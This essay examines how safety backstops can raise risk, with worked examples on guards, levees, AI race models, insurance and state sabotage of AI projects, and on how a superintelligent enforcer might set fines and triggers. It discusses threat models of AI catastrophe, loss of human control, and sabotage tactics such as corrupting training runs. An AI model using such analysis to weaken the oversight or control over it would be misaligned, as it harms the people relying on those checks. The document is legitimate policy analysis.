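After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that the extra guards could make the plants less secure.

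Sagan gave three reasons. An extra component can bring down the whole system. A third engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but it can also catch fire. Similarly, a new guard might be working for the terrorists. People also shirk when they think somebody else will do the job. And managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, which is moral hazard in its usual form.

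To illustrate shirking, Sagan supposed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) uses milder assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

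| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless, while under the mildest assumption extra guards keep helping. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth, but thought it unlikely that extra guards would make a force useless, since experienced managers at many sites employ large guard forces.

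Larger forces can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expected such guards to be more willing to fight if they had enough colleagues to win. Guards in a larger force can also work in pairs, so a single traitor can do less harm. Mock attacks could help measure these effects, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

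*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In an earlier version of the work, managers hire more guards whenever security falls short. Traitors among the new guards make security worse, so the managers hire even more. Shirking wastes money but does not defeat the policy by itself. That result depends on the assumption that every guard stays at least 55 per cent effective, so enough hiring can always make up for the shirking. Ghaffarzadegan suggests strengthening supervision as the force grows.

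In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) describes a real case that may involve shirking. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a smaller team might have missed the switches too. Psychologists have better evidence that bystanders are less likely to act when others are present. Unlike bystanders, however, inspectors have a duty to check and may lose their jobs for doing it badly.

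### How a second check can let more faults through

Suppose a regulator inspects laboratories and catches 90 of every 100 dangerous faults, and a second check catches a fixed share of the rest.

| Second check | Faults the regulator misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Catches 60%, regulator as careful as before | 10 | 4 |
| Catches 60%, regulator relaxes | 30 | 12 |
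| Catches 95%, regulator relaxes | 30 | 1.5 |
| Catches 95%, regulator nearly gives up | 70 | 3.5 |

In the third row the regulator still catches 70 faults out of 100, but it misses three times as many as before. The second check cuts the number that get through only by a factor of 2.5, so more faults get through overall. As with the laboratory and the weak enforcer, careful regulators lose the most by relaxing.

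A check that catches 95 per cent of faults is worth having even if the regulator nearly gives up. The danger comes if the enforcer then breaks down or humans switch it off. Seventy faults would get through, seven times the ten that got through before there was an enforcer. The regulator could not recover quickly if its experienced inspectors had retired and nobody had trained new ones.

This weakens a safeguard in some of the proposals. Rost's arrangement lets humans suspend or dissolve the system, and Goertzel's AI Nanny must eventually hand over control. People who had forgotten how to manage without an enforcer would be reluctant to suspend even a bad one.

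The table also assumes that the second check is as good at finding the faults the regulator missed as it is at finding any others. If the regulator and the enforcer both rely on the laboratory's own records, a falsified record could fool them both. If three of the 100 faults are hidden in this way, at least three will get through, however carefully the regulator and the enforcer work. An enforcer that gathered its own evidence would be a much better second check than one that reread the regulator's files.

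### Building behind levees

Protection can also make the eventual disaster larger. Firefighters who put out every small forest fire allow dead wood to build up, so a fire that escapes them does more damage. Levees make low-lying land seem safe enough to build on, so a flood that breaches them destroys more property.

In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, Burby (2006) calls this the safe development paradox. He argues that by trying to make dangerous areas safer, the US government greatly increased the damage a disaster could do there. Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 per cent of New Orleans in August 2005, largely because levees failed. Kousky and Zeckhauser write that the disaster killed more than a thousand people and displaced up to a million. They note that the levees were built for a weaker class of hurricane, though poor design or construction may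 also have been to blame.

Suppose a river floods a village of 100 houses once every 10 years and destroys them all, an average loss of 10 houses a year. A levee reduces the floods to one every 100 years, and a town grows behind it. If the town has 500 houses, the average loss falls to 5 a year, but each flood destroys five times as many houses. If it has 2,000 houses, the average loss is 20 a year, twice what it was before the levee. Even then the levee may be worthwhile, because it gives many more families somewhere to live.

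In the basic example, all catastrophes were equally bad. But with an enforcer in place, laboratories might build far more powerful systems, and hospitals and power grids might come to depend on them. The enforcer could then lower both the chance of a catastrophe and the average loss, but make the worst possible catastrophe too large to recover from.

Burby's second paradox is that local people suffer most in a disaster, yet their officials pay too little attention to making towns less vulnerable. Federal protection may not be the cause, since officials might neglect rare floods anyway. But the paradox suggests that a government might not prepare for an enforcer's failure even though its own citizens would suffer. Burby also finds that local planning can reduce losses, so local precautions are still useful under federal protection.

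### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures may be dangerous for a similar reason. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher, but will not save her. If she falls now she may break a few bones, and if she falls later she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The same reasoning applies to AI if four premises hold:

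1. A safety failure will certainly occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that we should not make AI safer. They invite anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They do not object to locked doors or sterile surgical instruments, because these do not help burglars or scalpels become more dangerous.

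The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose AI will certainly fail without an enforcer and do 10 units of damage. With an enforcer, it has a 50% chance of never failing, but if it does fail, it fails later and does 15 units. The average damage falls to 7.5 units, even though a failure would be worse. The enforcer would increase the average damage only if a failure under it did more than 20 units.

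Cappelen and colleagues call this kind of reply optimism and give three arguments against it. Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety requires precision, while even clumsy uses of power can do great damage. And if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to think no enforcer would be perfect, but they do not make failure certain within any particular period. An enforcer with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing within a century.

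Delay is also valuable in itself. If a catastrophe is going to kill everybody, most people would rather it came in 200 years than in five. Cappelen and colleagues consider the related reply that AI's benefits might outweigh an eventual disaster, and answer that an AI able to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a fair objection to promises of utopia, but it is weaker against the ordinary wish to live longer. They also concede that once a fall is high enough to kill, extra height makes it no worse, though they suggest that AI might do even worse things than kill everyone.

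A third difficulty is that the argument focuses on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die overall, so you should obviously save it. They reply that in real life the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Leaving the city aside, that would justify abandoning the village only if the town's response made the attack on it at least 7 percentage points less likely to succeed. So the argument is strongest where small disasters are effective warnings.

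A last-resort enforcer would prevent fewer small failures than ordinary safety measures do, but it would stop the medium-sized disasters that might otherwise frighten people into changing course. It could partly make up for this by publishing accounts of what had nearly happened, although a report of a near miss may frighten people less than actual deaths.

Another reply is to limit the harm from a fall. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such mitigation could prevent a final catastrophe, because it depends on the same fallible people and some damage cannot be undone. They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber get higher but which she could also grab as she fell. Such handles might be a good idea even if they led to a higher fall. Local shutdown systems and emergency plans that worked without the enforcer would play the same role in a society that relied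 on one.

### One enforcer or many

Bostrom has warned that a singleton makes all of humanity depend on one decision-maker. Whether having several would be safer depends on how far a catastrophe can spread.

Suppose ten regions each have an enforcer with a 10 per cent chance of failing this century, while a single world enforcer would have a 2 per cent chance. If a catastrophe stays in the region where it starts, the world loses one region on average with separate enforcers and a fifth of a region with a world enforcer. But if the separate enforcers fail independently, they will almost certainly not all fail, while the world enforcer has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything. Anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than losing one region should prefer the ten.

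If the catastrophe is an engineered plague that no neighbour can keep out, one failure is enough to lose the whole world. The chance that at least one of the ten enforcers fails is 65 per cent, so the single enforcer is much safer.

These figures don't account for how people respond to protection. Under a single world enforcer, regulators everywhere could grow careless at the same time, and nobody would find out how much they depended on the enforcer until it failed. With ten regional enforcers, an early failure that stayed in one region would warn the other nine.

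## Would AI developers take more risk if they counted on a backstop?

Nobody has studied AI developers who expected a superintelligent enforcer to save them. The research that deals directly with AI is mostly about safety measures, or governments that might pay when something goes wrong. These resemble a backstop in that they reduce what a developer can expect to lose by hurrying.

### Better safety research and a faster race

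The climber in the last section went higher because of the chalk. In the economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, AI laboratories similarly take more risk when safety improves, but the added risk offsets only part of the safety gain.

Three laboratories race through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster brings its profits sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one of the laboratories ruins all three.

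Gan measures the benefit of waiting by the "value of a month", which is the amount of danger that one more month of delay removes. (A value of 1 per cent means that the month lowers the total hazard, the monthly risks added together, by 0.01.) A racing laboratory will wait only if a month is worth at least 8.3 per cent:

- 0.25 points because waiting delays its profits;
- 0.5 points because two-thirds of the danger its speed adds falls on its rivals, so it ignores that part;
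- 7.5 points because a rival might win the prize while it waits.

If a rule set the same speed for all three, none could overtake another by hurrying, and waiting a month would be worthwhile at only 0.25 per cent.

Suppose safety research becomes more productive. A month of waiting then removes a larger share of the remaining danger, but less danger remains. At racing speed these effects nearly cancel out. Research that is 10 per cent more productive lowers the value of waiting a month by about 2 per cent, which takes it below the 8.3 per cent that the laboratories require, so they speed up until waiting is worthwhile again.

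| Productivity of safety research | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe if that share had stayed at 50% | Actual chance of catastrophe | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times baseline | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice baseline | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The offset is smaller in the last row because the laboratories have reached their top speed in the model, which requires them to keep 5 per cent of their computing power for safety.

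The laboratories would also go as fast as they could if safety research were a quarter less productive than the baseline, because waiting would never improve safety enough to be worth the delay.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities. The model shows how an offset could arise among AI developers, but it cannot be used to estimate how large a real one would be.

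Gan does not include an enforcer, but we can make a rough calculation from the published figures. Suppose an enforcer stops half of all crises and charges the laboratories nothing. Waiting then prevents only half as much danger as before, so the laboratories race at full speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, but it would have fallen to 50 per cent at their old speed, so the faster racing offsets 28 per cent of the reduction. With an enforcer that stops nine crises in ten, the offset is only 4 per cent, because the laboratories were already racing so hard that they could speed up only a little. Even if they race at full speed, an enforcer that stops more than about 18 per cent of crises lowers the chance of catastrophe.

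### A race that firms can call off

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that faster progress on safety encourages firms to hold back. In their model, two firms observe each other's actions, and each can race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a racing firm. A disaster can strike only if at least one firm's technology is ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits.

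Firms that are "pacing" keep level with safety, so they avoid all danger but grow more slowly than they could. Whether they will accept this depends on three rates: α, at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, at which its rival's progress lowers them; and g, the speed of safety progress, where racing speed is 1. Suppose disasters occur at a constant rate once a firm is ahead of safety. Pacing can then last if the disaster rate is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can last if it is at most (1 − g)α. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1.

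| Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing can last if the disaster rate is at least | Racing can last if the disaster rate is at most | Result when the disaster rate is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by matching its speed. In the middle row, each firm holds back or races depending on which it expects the other to do.

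The models differ mainly in who benefits from better safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that don't get ahead of safety face no danger, so faster safety progress rewards restraint. In Gan's model, laboratories face some danger at any speed, and better safety research protects the hasty ones too. Gan's laboratories also each choose one speed and keep to it, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so a firm that breaks away may start a race that leaves it worse off.

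A last-resort enforcer would protect firms that had already gone too far, but it would not help firms keep up with safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower risk of disaster favours racing. Suppose g is 0.5 and the disaster rate is 1.2. All-out racing cannot last, and two firms that start level with safety can pace forever without danger. An enforcer that stops three in four disasters cuts the rate to 0.3. The firms then race instead of pacing, and because the race never ends, a disaster will eventually happen.

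In both models, a free guarantee would make developers hurry, but the models give different results for whether the world would be worse off. That depends on how much restraint developers would show without a guarantee. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of several other American AI companies supported the idea. But the safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House that month sets no limit on speed.

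An enforcer with good surveillance might also help developers hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress for too long, because the firm can build a large lead before its rival reacts. An enforcer that promptly told every laboratory what the others had built would remove the temptation to race ahead in secret.

### People in a simulated race

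In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play competing technology companies in online pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

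Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4. However, a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Lowering the maximum chance of a setback from 90 to 60 per cent is like adding an enforcer that prevents a third of setbacks. The two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, whereas moral hazard would have led the 60 per cent group to choose it more. Players who were more willing to take risks in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose Unsafe either.

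The size of the prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win outright. That choice carried a 10 per cent chance of a setback in one group and 7 per cent in the other, but in both groups it raised the player's expected winnings from 59 units to about 100.

Players reacted more strongly to each other. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who had just played Safe were less likely to switch to Unsafe if they were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Being ahead did not seem to restrain players who had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for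 these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

If real developers behave like these players, a guarantee that tempted one developer to cut corners could lead the others to do the same. But the game left out two important features of a backstop, since a setback hurt only the player who caused it and nobody stepped in to prevent one.

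### Expecting help from the government

The government might already rescue AI developers after a disaster. Carelessness that comes from expecting such help is called charity hazard. Trout argues that it will affect AI companies only if the disaster would be large enough to force the government to respond and the industry is so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. Trout thinks AI will meet the first condition until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they fear, and is getting closer to meeting the second.

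A government could help in ways other than a bailout, such as containing the damage, supporting the victims, or offering the company cheap loans and contracts to speed its recovery. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found little charity of this kind, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds.

A disaster might instead turn the public against the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the Fukushima accident in 2011, nuclear companies in the United States and Japan faced public anger and tougher regulation, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout points out that a developer who expects such a backlash has less reason to expect a bailout. A backlash and a bailout could still occur together, since a government might save the industry while punishing the company that caused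 the disaster.

The fear of a backlash is also a weak restraint on any one company, because careful companies suffer along with careless ones. American nuclear operators recognised this after Three Mile Island and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A backstop enforcer that stopped accidents before the public heard of them could remove even this restraint.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

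In November 2025, the idea of a government guarantee for an AI company caused a public dispute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" could help it pay for advanced chips, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. She said such a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing", as quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Late that night, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point".

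The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, promised that there would be no federal bailout. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* reported that Sacks also said the country had at least five major companies building frontier models. In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

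Friar's original remark illustrates how a guarantee could speed up the race. Like a bank's creditors under a guarantee, OpenAI's lenders would charge less and worry less about its finances, so the company could build more than its prospects would justify. Sacks's answer is reassuring if only one company fails. But if all five had borrowed heavily to build similar data centres, they might fail together, and the government would face the same choice as a regulator whose banks have all made the same bad loans.

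Some critics thought OpenAI was trying to make itself too important to fail. A letter to Sacks on the Senate Banking Committee's website raised the possibility that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the public would have to rescue it. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Sherer urged policymakers to prepare to resist any demand for a rescue.

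The argument returned in November 2026, amid worries about a crash in AI shares. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, asked Democrats to reject public funding for a bailout under any circumstances. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) suggested that AI companies and their investors might be gambling on a rescue like those of 2008, and wanted Congress to make clear that none would come.

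The critics suspect that developers expect a bailout, but they have not shown that any company borrowed or built more because of that expectation. Their proposed remedy also runs into the Samaritan's dilemma. A bailout would cover investors' losses but wouldn't protect the world from a dangerous machine, so it would make a catastrophe more likely only indirectly, for instance by funding a faster race among developers.

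### Charging for the guarantee

A government that cannot convincingly refuse to help could charge for its help in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes requiring developers of the largest models to pay the government a risk-based fee for every training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would answer a regular survey on how likely each one is.

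Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout would make most respondents independent and might leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The survey would also use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, people earn more by answering honestly if most others do.

If the experts decide that a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the fee is $100 million, and a precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $50 million. The developer has this incentive even if it could never pay for the disaster, or if nobody would survive to sue it.

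The incentive disappears if the fee does not depend on a developer's precautions. Trout criticizes an earlier American nuclear scheme for setting each plant's fee by its maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully. But Trout also recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. Unless the experts judged each developer separately, such a fee would encourage smaller training runs but not safer ones.

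A backstop enforcer would make the right fee harder to set. If the enforcer stopped nine disasters in ten, the expected harm would fall to $10 million, and the same precaution would save the developer only $5 million. So the fee, like a penalty, would have to depend on the chance of a crisis rather than the chance of a disaster.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest sharing the cost of AI catastrophes in layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is the last layer. AI developers might similarly insure one another through a jointly owned company, which would give each a reason to check on the others. In return for promising to cover the largest losses, the government could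 demand better security, more openness and a premium. Trout and colleagues contrast this with the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy and which seems to have created moral hazard.

Sharing losses may not be enough to make companies watch each other. American nuclear operators became liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but Trout notes that they set up a mutual insurer and an effective inspection system only after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance.

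The scheme is also weakest for the disasters that a backstop enforcer exists to prevent. The companies pay no more than their $13 billion through the scheme, whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion. The government would have to charge for its own layer of coverage according to risk, or regulate the developers directly.

### Rivals who would sabotage the project

An intervention that destroys a developer's work is much less comforting to the developer than a bailout. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any foreign AI project that seems too dangerous. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state might begin by spying on a project and secretly corrupting its training, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling systems, and finally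 bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence and prevents many accidents in which humans would lose control.

A backstop's effect on a developer depends partly on how much the developer would lose if it were used. In the example of one laboratory, the laboratory would lose 8 units in a catastrophe, and without a backstop it takes a 20 per cent risk of causing one. The backstop is sabotage by rival states, which stops half of all crises. If the laboratory loses 12 units in each attack, it cuts its risk of a crisis to 10 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent. If it loses only 2, perhaps because its own government pays for a new data centre, it raises its risk of a crisis to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 17.5 per cent, only slightly below the 20 per cent without sabotage.

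However, the rivals in Hendrycks and colleagues' account attack careful projects as well as careless ones, because a project that stays under control could give one country power over all the others. A laboratory therefore cannot protect itself from attack just by being careful. It would do better to slow down, admit foreign inspectors, or hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues favour inspections and think burying a large data centre would be slow and extremely expensive. But if some developers chose secrecy anyway, their rivals would find it harder to trust one another and hold back.

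In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of attack would reliably deter anyone. Each state would have to believe that its rivals took superintelligence seriously and would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons on the correct assumption that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz thinks a central danger is that the threat might be real but nobody would believe it. Developers would then race as if there were no threat, and the attacks would come anyway.

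Governments might also rely too much on sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that their system can work without long treaty negotiations, as long as states recognise the situation they are in. A government that agreed might put less effort into negotiating limits on dangerous projects, since it could sabotage a foreign one later. But Mowshowitz suspects that sabotage would delay a project by only a few months. If he is right, that government would have very little time to negotiate the treaty it had neglected.

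## Which mandates produce too much risk, and which too much caution?

A backstop that imposes no loss on a laboratory encourages it to hurry, while one that wrecks its data centre may make it more careful than it would be with no backstop. A mandate can therefore leave people too bold, or it can cause overdeterrence by frightening them out of worthwhile work. Legal scholars have studied both errors, because courts also punish people after the fact under rules that are hard to predict.

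### Uncertain rules

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, imagines a firm with a 1 per cent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could alter its operations to limit the damage to $5 million. The change would save society $10,000 on average, so the firm should make it if it costs less than that. But the courts hold the firm liable for only a quarter of its leaks, so its average liability without the change is $15,000. The firm's incentive to make the change depends on how often the courts would hold it liable afterwards.

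| Chance of having to pay for a leak after the change | Average liability after the change | What the firm saves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12,500 | $2,500 | Too little care |
| 20% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Too little care |
| 10% | $5,000 | $10,000 | About right |
| 5% | $2,500 | $12,500 | Too much care |

The chance of escaping liability makes the firm less careful. But if better behaviour also makes liability less likely, the firm has an extra reason to improve, and this can outweigh the first effect. Under a traditional rule, courts that catch one offence in four should multiply the penalty by four. In the third row, that would give the firm a $40,000 incentive to make a change worth $10,000.

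Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, work out the general condition under which people take too much care or too little. They find that either can happen even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. People who dislike risk lean further towards caution.

Too little care is most likely when the ideal level of risk is close to zero, as it often will be with catastrophes. A laboratory that cuts its risk from two in a million to one in a million halves the danger. But if its directors can estimate the enforcer's limit only to within one in a thousand, the cut hardly changes their chance of punishment.

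### Doctors who fear lawsuits

The best evidence of overdeterrence comes from defensive medicine, which is care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. American soldiers on active duty cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either case. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these differences and the closure of some base hospitals to measure how the threat of a lawsuit affects care.

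According to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018), soldiers who could not sue received about 5 per cent less hospital care and 22 per cent fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse, though they could not rule it out. The effect may differ elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

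Surveys make the problem look larger. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84.4 per cent of 211 doctors reported practising defensively, though mostly not very often. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* cites a Chicago survey that found that over 90 per cent of senior medical students and trainee doctors provided extra services of little clinical value. Nearly all doctors may practise defensively now and then without adding much to total spending.

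In the Chicago survey, 34 per cent of the students and 43 per cent of the trainees also admitted sometimes withholding risky services or avoiding high-risk patients. This is closer than ordering unnecessary scans to what the people running a laboratory might do out of fear. An unnecessary scan wastes money, but a patient whom every doctor avoids gets no treatment. A study of people already in hospital would largely miss such patients.

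Overcaution can also reinforce itself. Once most doctors order an unnecessary scan, a doctor who omits it looks negligent. An enforcer that judged laboratories by what other laboratories normally did could make them increasingly overcautious in the same way.

### Fining a laboratory that needs the enforcer

The laboratory in the basic example gains 12x − 10x² from running a risk x of a crisis, and loses 8 in a catastrophe. The enforcer stops 90 per cent of crises. Suppose it now charges a fine, c, each time it stops one. The laboratory chooses x to get the most out of

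12x − 10x² − 0.8x − 0.9cx

which gives

x = (12 − 0.8 − 0.9c)/20 = 0.56 − 0.045c

Whether that is too much risk depends on what level is best for society. Suppose a catastrophe costs society 40, including the laboratory's 8, and each intervention costs 1. We count the laboratory's gains as gains to society and ignore the fine because somebody else receives the money. The best level of risk is then (12 − 4 − 0.9)/20, or 0.355.

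| Fine (c) | Risk the laboratory takes (x) | Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 5.6% | 0.84 |
| 4.56 | 0.355 | 3.6% | 1.26 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 2.0% | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.14 |

The laboratory takes too much risk when there is no fine. A fine of 12 eliminates almost all of the danger but also most of the research, and society is worse off than with no fine.

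The enforcer may also intervene in harmless work by mistake. Suppose it does so at a rate of 0.5x, because laboratories that take more risks look more suspicious, and charges the same fine. The laboratory now expects to pay 1.4c for each unit of risk instead of 0.9c, so it chooses x = 0.56 − 0.07c. The fine of 4.56, which was right without false alarms, now cuts x to 0.24. The right fine falls to 2.93, if false alarms do no other harm. Refunding the fine after each mistake would make 4.56 right again.

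Random false alarms do not change a laboratory's choice of x, because it cannot avoid them by being careful, but they may lead it to close. With a fine of 4.56 and no false alarms, the laboratory's expected payoff is 1.26 a year. If the yearly chance of a random false alarm rises above 28 per cent, it does better to shut down.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model of a firm that audits applicants to catch cheats. Beyond a certain point, more audits drive away honest, qualified people. A firm that doesn't care about false accusations chooses few audits and severe penalties, while a planner who does care audits more and punishes less. An enforcer with good surveillance could likewise rely on milder fines, since it would catch most offenders.

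### How soon to act, and on how much evidence

A backstop enforcer waits until a catastrophe threatens, which could be as early as when a laboratory orders dangerous equipment or as late as when its machine has escaped. Laboratories that expect a last-minute rescue can take the whole risk before the enforcer acts. Acting earlier limits the risk they can take, but it also affects more people who would have done no harm.

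Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, compare penalties for risky acts with penalties for actual harm. In their simplest model, the two deter equally well. If one risky act in ten does harm, a fine of 10 for every act costs offenders the same on average as a fine of 100 for each harmful one, but it punishes ten times as many people.

Bank supervision offers some evidence on early action. *History of the Eighties*, from a symposium of the US deposit insurer, reports that most banks cut their assets and dividends after supervisors identified them as troubled. They generally did not turn to riskier business, which a bank with little left to lose might do. In 1991 Congress required regulators to intervene early, once a bank's capital fell below set levels. According to Aggarwal and Jacques, regulators could also close a failing bank while it still had some capital.

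Capital falls only after a bank's condition has worsened, so *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* concluded that the rule was likely to take effect too late. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies of the later financial crisis, which found that the rule did not restore troubled banks to health and that losses on failed banks were proportionately higher than before the rule existed. The severity of the crisis probably explains some of those losses. But early action needs an early warning sign, and nobody yet knows what a reliable one would be for an AI laboratory.

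The enforcer must also decide how much evidence it needs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 experiments would cause a catastrophe. With a narrow trigger, the enforcer stops 7 of these and 5 harmless ones, while with a wide trigger it stops all 10 and 99 harmless ones. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a group of countries voting on whether to retaliate for an attack. Requiring fewer votes makes their threat more credible, but also makes them more likely to retaliate for an accident or against the wrong country. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011), a lower standard of proof deters more harm but also discourages good conduct, and the best standard can be far from "more likely than not".

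However, the enforcer can use different standards for stopping an experiment and for punishing a laboratory. It could halt all 109 experiments, compensate the laboratories running the 99 harmless ones for the delay, and fine only the laboratories it could show had been reckless. The compensation would have to be modest, or laboratories could profit from looking dangerous. A mandate that combined a wide trigger with automatic penalties would discourage laboratories the most.

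### What the laboratory gets back

The simplest penalty is to leave some of the damage unrepaired. Suppose a crisis ruins laboratory equipment worth 3 before the enforcer stops it. If the enforcer does not replace the equipment, the loss acts as a fine of 3, and the laboratory chooses x = 0.425. If the enforcer does replace it, the laboratory goes back to 0.56. The penalty is credible because the enforcer only has to do nothing to impose it.

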